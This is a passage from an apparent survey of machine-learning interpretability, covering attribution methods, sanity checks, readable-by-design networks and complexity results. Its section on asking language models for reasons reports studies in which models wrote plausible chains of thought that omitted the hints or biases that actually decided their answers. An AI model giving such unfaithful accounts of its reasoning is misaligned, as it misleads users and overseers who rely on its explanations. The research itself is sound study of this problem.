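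The bright areas usually lay on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest and got 46.4% wrong, while the winner got 29.9% wrong. But the Simonyan group's network had never trained on the positions of objects, and it did better than their 2012 entry, which had trained on positions and got 50.0% wrong.

For a ReLU network, the gradient is exactly the set of weights that OpenBox computes for the region around the example. A saliency map therefore describes the network accurately, but only within that region. In the XOR network at (1, 1), the gradient is −1 for each input, which correctly predicts the effect of a small change. It also implies that lowering both inputs to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 2, but the actual output at (0, 0) is 0.

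*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out another limit of gradients. The gradient of a car detector shows what would make a picture more or less of a car, but most people want to know what makes it a car now. Integrated Gradients, a method also from 2017, tries to answer the second question. It starts from a reference such as a black picture, moves to the real picture in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by how much the pixel changed. The results add up to the difference between the detector's outputs for the two pictures, so each pixel gets a share of the output itself.

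### LIME: a selection stage for one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to gradients or weights and so works on any model. It explains one prediction as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make many copies with random parts removed. In photographs, removed patches turn grey.
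3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. Use the lasso to select a few parts, then fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from those parts alone.

The last step applies the selection stage of an old pipeline to the model's outputs for one input. The reader gets a short list of named items, each with a weight, even if the features inside the model have no names.

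Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME's word lists on models for which they knew which words were used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most 10 words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these models used. This is encouraging, but the check is only possible for models that people can already interpret.

The examples that made LIME popular involve classifiers that relied on shortcuts. A support vector machine separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME's list for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words by hand and retrained. Accuracy on the original test messages fell to 88.6%, but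 accuracy on web pages about the two subjects rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. Most people with no training in machine learning could tell from the explanations which version would do better on the web pages, even though that version had scored lower on the original test.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures stood in snow, and none of the huskies did. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they saw the image patches that LIME marked as important, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

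This classifier is also one of the rare cases that separate the two proposed causes of opacity, learned features and non-linear layers. It was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of a trained network. Anyone could have printed its weights, but none would have been labelled "snow", because they applied to learned features. Explaining the classifier meant translating those features back into parts of a photograph.

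LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the kinds of parts that someone chose in the first step. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No list of patches can explain that label, because the colour is everywhere in the image. They also warn that if the model is very non-linear even near the input being explained, no linear fit will be faithful. LIME can, however, measure how poorly the fit matches the model.

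### Shapley values, and what they do with XOR

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that LIME and several other methods all explain an output as a sum of contributions from the inputs. Their own method, SHAP, chooses the best way to divide the output using Lloyd Shapley's rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when we know only the inputs in the set S. Learning one more input, i, changes that average, and the size of the change depends on what we knew already. The Shapley value of i is its average change over every order in which we could learn the inputs:

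φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

XOR at the input (1, 1) shows how it works. Suppose an unknown input is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| What we know | Average output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 |
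| x1 = 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 0 |

If we learn x1 first, the average output stays at 0.5, a change of 0. If we learn it second, the average falls from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5. Both orders count equally, so x1 gets the average of the two changes, −0.25, and by symmetry so does x2. The two values add up to −0.5, the full difference between the actual output of 0 and the average output of 0.5.

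The additive model 1 − 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 also averages 0.5 and outputs 0 at (1, 1). Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from its average, which here is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 for each input. The two models get identical explanations, but they respond differently when the inputs change. If x1 changes to 0, the additive model's output rises to 0.5 and XOR's rises to 1. If both change to 0, the additive model outputs 1 and XOR outputs 0. XOR's output depends entirely on the interaction between its inputs, which the explanation doesn't show.

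Several explanations together hint at the difference. At (0, 1), x2 gets a value of +0.25 for XOR but still −0.25 for the additive model. A reader who compares many cases can notice that the same value of x2 raises the output in one case and lowers it in another, but a customer who receives a single explanation cannot.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties. The shares add up to the output, absent inputs get nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model raises that input's contribution in every situation. But the proof gives a unique division only for a given v(S), and people still have to choose how to average the output when an input is unknown. Suppose a bank's file contains income twice, and the model uses only the first copy. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over cases that match the known inputs. Knowing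 the second copy therefore reveals the first, so each gets half the credit, even though the model ignores the second. Their usual shortcut for computing the values treats the inputs as independent and gives all the credit to the first copy. Both results are called SHAP values. The number of sets also doubles with each new input, so people rely on approximations for models with many inputs.

### Several answers to one question

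The different methods, applied to XOR at (1, 1), give quite different numbers:

| Method | Value for each input |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 |
| LIME, if removing an input sets it to 0 and halves the copy's weight | −0.33 |
| Shapley values, with unknown inputs equally likely to be 0 or 1 | −0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives 0 because the gradient is +1 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second. LIME's answer depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If distant copies count as much as near ones, it also gives 0. If they count for almost nothing, it approaches −1. The answers differ because each method measures something different, and none of them is a mistake.

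Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% reported encountering conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that when the same team tested six methods on four benchmarks, the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5. It argues that much of this disagreement is expected because the methods compute different quantities. A user should first check that two methods explain the same output in terms of the same features and fill in missing inputs the same way, and any disagreement that remains after those checks is informative.

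How much the methods agree also depends on what they are used for. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (August 2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. Either method would give a bank roughly the same shortlist, but the bank could not safely tell a customer which feature mattered most. By contrast, in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), two closely related methods ranked the channels of sleep recordings in nearly the same order. Such agreement is weak evidence that the rankings are right, because closely related methods can share the same faults.

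Retraining causes further instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that in 68% of 77 public datasets, training the same kind of model again from a different random start could change which features SHAP ranked higher. The cause is overlap between features, as in Breiman's hepatitis data. The paper proves that when features overlap, no ranking can at once reflect each model correctly, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Averaging over many trained models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable features then tie. For a bank that must explain a decision made by the model it uses, a ranking that changes with the model is correct, and it misleads only people who read it as a fact about borrowers.

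### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map that highlights a bird can look convincing even if it only traces the bird's outline, which can be done without the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained networks, including a large one for ImageNet photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, recomputing the maps after each step. If a method explains the network, its maps should look very different once the learned weights are gone.

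Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which computes gradients only back to the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps did not change, however many layers were random. It works like the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, which makes the maps sharper. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps together, also failed. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The bird remained visible in its maps after many layers had been randomized, although the signs of the pixels' values soon bore no relation to the original ones. Methods like this one, which multiply the gradient by the input, tend to reproduce the input's shapes whatever the gradient is.

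Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures, but its Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as evidence.

A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the outcome depends on the pictures. When a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a good explanation looks much like an outline of the object. The reply's experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The method can therefore reflect what a network has learned. But most photographs have no second object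 to serve as a control, and on ordinary ones a user couldn't tell the method's map of a trained network from its map of a random one.

Méloux and colleagues had found many rival explanations of a tiny XOR network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that nearly every way of explaining networks has the same problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. The researchers had run so many statistical tests that some gave positive results by chance.

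Their own experiments test probes rather than attributions. A probe is a small linear model trained to predict some property, such as whether a film review is positive, from the numbers inside a network. They trained probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model did far better than guessing, which researchers often take as a sign that the model has learned about sentiment. But at every layer, their results were statistically indistinguishable from those for the random copies. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still detect words that tend to appear in positive or negative reviews.

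Some findings held up in this comparison. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, still did better on the middle layers of the trained model than on the random copies. Another language model encoded where places are on the map better than its random copies did, though much of that information was already present in the word pieces at the input. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to run this comparison routinely. With 20 random copies, an explanation that scores higher on the trained network than on all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

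### The impossibility theorem

An explanation method can depend on the model and still fail to answer the question someone has. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) considers questions such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both concern what the model does when one input changes near the example.

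The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and its average over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

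- The input can vary within an interval around the example, and the baseline includes some values outside that interval.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include ones with any chosen behaviour inside the interval and simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these conditions, inferring the model's local behaviour from the attribution alone is not guaranteed to work better than random guessing. In the worst case, the rate of correct detections is no higher than the rate of false alarms.

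A model with one input shows why. Suppose a bank's score depends only on income, and an applicant with €40,000 has a score of 10. Near €40,000, a higher income means a higher score. Since income is the only input, its SHAP value is, by completeness, 10 minus the average score of past applicants. If rich applicants score so high that the average is 15, the value is −5. If the bank changes only the scores of the rich, so that the average drops to 5, the value becomes +5. The sign changes because of the scores of people with quite different incomes, even though the applicant's own score is still 10 and earning more would still raise it.

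This worst-case result assumes nothing about training, which might rarely produce such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real networks on five tables of data and three sets of pictures. They trained ten networks on each and picked 20 test examples. To find the true answer for each feature they studied, they moved it up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and reran the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the pictures. The picture tests were harsh because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people normally look at whole regions of a heatmap.

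The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly identify which inputs matter for small enough changes. For linear models, every common method gives the right answer. Later papers sometimes cite the theorem as if it ruled out every attribution method.

### Where attributions are useful

Attributions have been most useful for raising suspicions that people then test in another way. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for instance, confirmed what their heatmap suggested by pasting the source credit onto a picture of a car. With the header words and the snow, too, a person recognised something that shouldn't matter and could check it. A heatmap that is only roughly right can still direct someone to the corner of an X-ray, and a false lead only wastes an experiment.

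Adding up the scores over large regions also makes them easier to use, because it avoids the question of which individual pixel mattered. Montavon and colleagues describe work that compared the total inside the box around an object with the total outside it, to measure how much a network relied on the background.

Running the model again answers a definite question about a change better than any attribution does. A company could answer the Austrian phone customer this way, for example. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a harder case, checking whether a group of ten pixels can alter the output of a fairly smooth model by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time with no false alarms. That is practical for one suspected watermark, but it isn't a way to search a whole photograph for features that nobody has thought of. A list from a selection stage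 would have served that purpose.

Recent work has made checks on attributions more routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) proposes a new image network and tests its maps with Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal, which shows that the maps depend on the model but not that they describe it correctly. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which adapts the AGOP to explain single predictions, compares methods partly by remove-and-retrain. In this test, researchers delete the features that a method ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how far accuracy falls. The retrained model can use substitutes for the deleted features, so this tests whether the information was needed more than whether the original model used it.

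SHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, so they can explain the same prediction differently on different runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) measures how much explanations change when numbers such as age are grouped into bands. It counts a change as large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes that repetition alone produces. It also records whether the prediction itself changed, since an explanation ought to change along with the prediction.

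### Asking a language model for its reasons

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, by predicting word pieces. Its training rewards explanations that sound right to people. Nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the calculation that led to the answer.

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is more promising. Each new word piece depends on the text so far, so this reasoning can affect the answer. To test whether the reasoning is complete, researchers add something to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning includes it.

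In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased the prompts they gave to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they included sample questions whose correct option was always (A). In another, they suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points over 13 tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 of these explanations and found only one that mentioned the bias.

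Models trained to reason at length explain their answers more accurately, but not accurately enough to rely on. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions, for example that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the results show that a model can write several paragraphs of reasoning without mentioning what decided its answer.

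Written reasoning can still be useful despite such omissions. If a model writes that it chose an option because of the hint, that is a good lead, which anyone can test by removing the hint and running the model again. If the model doesn't mention the hint, that is much weaker evidence, because the hint may have had no effect or may have affected the answer without being mentioned. Some newer models pass rows of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing their intermediate steps in words. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, studies from 2026 found that these hidden steps often don't cause the answers that follow them.

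## From 2019: networks rebuilt with readable features

Post hoc explanations leave a network unchanged. In a 2019 paper, Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read from the start. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, a court or a bank could use the explanation as its model instead. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

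Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, mainly for tables whose columns already mean something. COMPAS, a tool American courts use, needs more than 130 facts about each person. On data from one county in Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS. They predict re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The long form is also prone to error. If people make a typing error in 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms contain at least one.

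Readable models can raise accuracy by exposing errors in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models helped find mistakes in the data, and correcting them brought bigger improvements.

This evidence comes from data in tables, though, and Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, hand-built features gave far worse results than a network. Nobody has a three-rule model that can tell frogs from trucks or continue a sentence. Results are mixed even on tables, since linear models came near the bottom of the TabArena benchmark in 2025. The trade-off seems to be small or absent for some tables and large for images and language, at least when the readable model starts from features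 that people define.

Researchers have therefore tried to keep the network and build readable parts into it. Their designs also test the two proposed causes of opacity. If networks are opaque because they lack a selection stage, a network that has one should be readable.

### A selection stage inside the network

LassoNet applies the idea of the lasso to a neural network. It adds a direct connection from each input to the output, alongside the hidden layers, and penalises the size of these direct weights. It also limits each input's first-layer weights to a fixed multiple of that input's direct weight. If the multiple is 10, an input with a direct weight of 0.2 can have first-layer weights of up to 2. When the penalty pushes an input's direct weight to zero, its first-layer weights also become zero, and the network no longer uses that input. The engineer gets a list of the inputs that remain.

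Other designs make a separate list of inputs for each example, because different facts may matter for different people. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes several designs with two networks: a selector that picks some of the inputs, and a predictor that answers from those alone. The system replaces the remaining inputs with a fixed value, usually zero. Training favours correct answers and short lists.

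This arrangement has a loophole, because the selector's choice of what to keep can itself carry information to the predictor. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C, so the temperature belongs on every day's list. The selector receives the temperature before choosing what to pass on, so it can keep the temperature on cold days and drop it on warm ones, and the predictor can learn that a zero means "warm". Every prediction is still correct, but the lists for warm days leave out the temperature, which was all that mattered. A selector could even pass on the whole answer this way, by keeping one column for "approve" and another for "refuse", whatever those columns contain.

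An earlier design called REAL-X closes the loophole by training the predictor first, on examples with randomly chosen inputs removed. Because the removals are random, the predictor doesn't learn to treat a missing input as a signal. But it has to work for every combination of missing inputs, and the number of combinations doubles with each added input.

Hide&Seek, the 2026 model, trains both networks together and replaces hidden inputs with random values from the same column instead of zeros. The selector gives each input a number m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

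z = m × actual value + (1 − m) × random value

If the temperature is 30°C, the random value is 12°C and m is 0.1, the predictor receives 13.8°C, which looks like a normal reading on a mild day. Blending also lets backpropagation adjust the selector, which it can't do directly through a yes-or-no choice. A penalty on m that starts weak and grows during training keeps the lists short.

Ellinson and colleagues tested the loophole on artificial data in which the sign of one input, the switch, determined which of two formulas produced the outcome, so the switch mattered in every example. Two older designs, INVASE and L2X, listed it in about 51% and 58% of examples, close to the 50% expected from a selector that drops the switch whenever it has one particular sign. REAL-X and Hide&Seek both had a median of 100%. Hide&Seek also handled interactions, finding both inputs when the outcome depended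 only on their product, while the lasso found neither.

Hide&Seek made more mistakes with overlapping columns. Ellinson and colleagues generated outcomes for real credit card records using the same switch formulas, and found that 28% to 39% of the inputs it listed were irrelevant. The safeguard is also incomplete in principle, because drawing each random value separately can produce combinations that never occur in real records. A predictor could learn to recognise these combinations, although the experiments found no sign of this.

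Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, trained a single network to output both a prediction and a sufficient reason for it. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the model's output whatever the other inputs are. For example, high income and no debt are a sufficient reason to approve a loan if no other detail, such as whether the applicant has a guarantor, would change the decision. During training, the network processes each example twice, the second time with the inputs outside the reason changed. Training penalizes the network if its prediction changes or its reason is long. In the strictest version, the training procedure searches for the changes most likely to overturn the prediction, but only within a small range around the original values. This makes the reasons more reliable but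 does not prove that any one of them is sufficient.

This kind of selection seems to reduce accuracy very little. Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-X and two ordinary models all got at least 99.1% right when telling handwritten 3s from 8s. Bassan and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks on image and text tasks.

But the networks stay opaque, because restoring the selection stage provides the missing list of inputs without explaining how the network combines them. The two-neuron loan network needs all three of its inputs, so a perfect selection stage would keep all three and leave the network's eleven numbers as hard to interpret as before. For a photograph, the list consists of pixels, and the reader still has to guess whether their colour, texture or outline mattered.

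### One curve per input

Additive models instead restrict how inputs are combined. In a neural additive model, each input has its own small network, and the model adds up the networks' outputs. Each network can have several hidden layers and hundreds of neurons. These neurons are no easier to read than any others, but nobody needs to read them. If a network takes in only age and outputs one number, a curve describes it completely, and anyone can draw that curve by running the network on every age from 0 to 110.

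The model has learned features, many non-linear layers and often no selection stage, but people can still read it because no neuron mixes two inputs. This makes it useful for separating the causes of opacity.

A model that adds up one curve per input leaves out interactions between inputs. Maps for pairs of inputs, like those in the pneumonia model, capture some of these interactions, but pairs are not always enough. In three-input parity, for example, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when any two inputs are known, so the best a model with curves and pair maps can do is output 0.5 every time. The 46 columns of the pneumonia data have 15,180 possible triples, and the interaction of three inputs can't be shown on a single flat map.

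On the hospital data, this restriction barely reduced performance. It does more harm with pictures. A linear model is the simplest kind of additive model, and on Chu and colleagues' pictures of coats and pullovers it did worse than a network with just ten hidden neurons, even though the pictures were small and the garment was always in the middle. In ordinary photographs, the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours. Language has the same problem, since "not" reverses the effect of the words after it.

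### Concepts with names

If single pixels mean nothing, the readable part of an image network has to come after some of its layers. Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, put it just before the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. Each training example needs the correct answer and labels for a set of named concepts. For a photograph of a bird, the answer might be the species, and the concepts might include "red breast" and "hooked beak". The first part of the network predicts a score for each concept. The second part uses only those scores to produce the answer, and in the original version it does this by taking a weighted sum. A birdwatcher could then see that "red breast" decided the answer, correct that score and run the last step again.

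However, a score can carry more information than its label describes. Suppose robins and bullfinches both have red breasts. Training both parts of the network together may lead it to give robins a score of 0.9 for "red breast" and bullfinches 0.8. Both scores mean yes, but a weight of 100 in the last step turns the difference into 10 points, enough to separate the species. Researchers call this concept leakage. Like the selector's loophole, it arises because training for accuracy uses any route by which information can reach the answer, including one that people built for explanation.

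One remedy is to train the two parts separately and give the second part the correct concept labels instead of predicted scores. Training then doesn't reward the first part for adding hidden information. But the second part can't use anything the concepts don't cover, so accuracy depends on whether someone thought of the right ones. The layers below the concepts are also still an ordinary network. If they detect "red breast" from the berries in the background, the concept list will look sensible even though it is wrong.

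Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built this design into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. People couldn't label concepts by hand in more than a trillion word pieces, so the company used other models to compile a library of over 33,000 concepts and to label the training text. Because no library covers everything in language, Steerling also has a larger set of unnamed concepts and a remainder for whatever neither set captures. The score of each possible next word piece is an exact sum:

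score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A reader can therefore see exactly how much each named concept contributed. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. In smaller experiments that spanned a thousandfold range of computing, the loss in performance from adding concepts stayed roughly constant as the models grew. These results are the best support so far for applying Rudin's argument to language.

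People can mostly read only the last step, though, because the layers that detect which concepts are present are still an ordinary deep network. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts, but they include unnamed concepts, so a model could score highly even if its named concepts had little effect. People also can't tell a concept's full effect from its name. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing" from the model's output, the model favoured unrelated words such as "breakpoints" until they restricted the subtraction to words that the concept had been promoting.

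### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between neurons rather than supplying concepts or a list. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a few dozen connections per neuron, compared with thousands in an ordinary network, which limits how much each neuron can mix unrelated things.

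To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task after they froze everything else at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

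One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. One early neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end. The model then outputs the matching mark. The model learned the "double or single" feature in training without anyone specifying it. A person can name this feature because the few available connections made it hard to spread the information across many neurons.

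In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit tracks the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close nested lists wrongly. The complete model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability, and the correct prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a diagram of it would be.

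Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Circuits were again usually smaller in the sparse models, even when counted in units instead of connections. But the search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do, so the diagrams themselves need more caution. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 units performed this nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 units.

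Drori also used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking only at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have used the first name, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits were small, readable and accurate on the original sentences, but they described a different method from the model's own. Drori blames the search procedure, not sparse training. The criticism weakens the 16-fold figure more than the bracket finding, which Gao and colleagues checked on the complete model.

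Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for instance, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". They then tested each rule on new text by switching the weight on only where the rule applied and checking whether this restored the original predictions.

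| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

The sparse models are a large improvement over ordinary ones, but at least 85% of their nonzero weights still have no short, accurate description. Such descriptions were more common among the weights with the biggest effect on predictions, where roughly a quarter had one.

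A related design limits how many neurons are active at once without restricting their connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any word piece. They gave another language model the texts that most activated a neuron, asked it to describe the neuron, and tested whether the description predicted the neuron's activity on other texts. The predictions were correct 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting stories. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The readable model needed eight times as many neurons to match the ordinary one.

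Removing connections after training does not have the same effect, at least for images. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, deleted 70% or 90% of a trained image network's weights and retrained the rest. The circuits for recognising single categories then contained fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. They contained slightly more units than before, and a reader has to interpret units one by one. Accuracy also fell by about 20 percentage points when 90% of the weights were deleted.

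Gao and colleagues estimate that their models, trained with few connections from the start, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. They could not keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both problems as unsolved. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones, so they also tried to interpret an existing ordinary network by training a sparse model alongside it, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal from "double quotation mark" to "single" and translated the change across, the ordinary network became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark.

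## From 2020: proofs that networks are harder to explain

Gao and colleagues measured readability by counting the connections in a circuit, and others tested how well a short description predicts what a neuron does. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a reader. They worked out how fast the time needed to answer common questions about a model's decisions grows with the model's size. For a given question, one kind of model counts as more interpretable than another if the question falls into an easier class of problem for that kind of model. This let them use proofs to test the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks.

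### Three questions about one decision

Take an applicant with a high income, no debt and no guarantor, whom the loan rule approves.

- *What is the smallest change that would flip the decision?* One change is enough. The bank would refuse the same person with a low income, or with some debt.
- *What is the smallest sufficient reason?* It is high income and no debt, since no single fact guarantees approval.
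- *If we fix some of the facts, what share of the possible applicants gets a loan?* Each way of filling in the remaining facts is called a completion. With only "high income" fixed there are four completions, and the bank approves three of them, or 75%. With only "no debt" fixed, it approves two of the four.

With three yes-or-no features, anyone can answer the question by checking all eight rows of a table. Each extra feature doubles the number of rows, so 100 features would need about 10³⁰. Answering is then practical only if some method avoids listing every row.

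Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes far longer. In the related class coNP, the quick check works for showing that the answer is "no".
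- Σ₂ᵖ, a harder class above NP, contains problems in which even checking a proposed solution may mean solving a coNP problem.
- #P contains the problems of counting how many solutions there are.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Researchers widely believe that these classes differ, and the comparisons below depend on that.

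| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Linear models are easier to explain because each feature contributes separately to the score. In the loan example, changing the applicant's income would lower the score by 2 points and changing "no debt" would lower it by 1, while adding a guarantor would raise it by 1. A computer can rank the features by how much changing each one would lower the score. It finds the smallest change that reverses the decision by flipping features from the top of the ranking until the decision changes. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason, if the computer instead keeps features fixed from the top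 until changing the others can't alter the decision. Keeping only income fixed allows the score to fall to 2, which is a refusal, but keeping both income and "no debt" fixed guarantees at least 3, which is an approval.

For a tree, the computer can go through each branch that ends in the opposite decision and count how many of the applicant's facts it contradicts. It can count completions by adding up the share of applicants that each approving branch covers. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder because there are exponentially many sets of features, although any one set is quick to check. In a network, even checking one set is hard.

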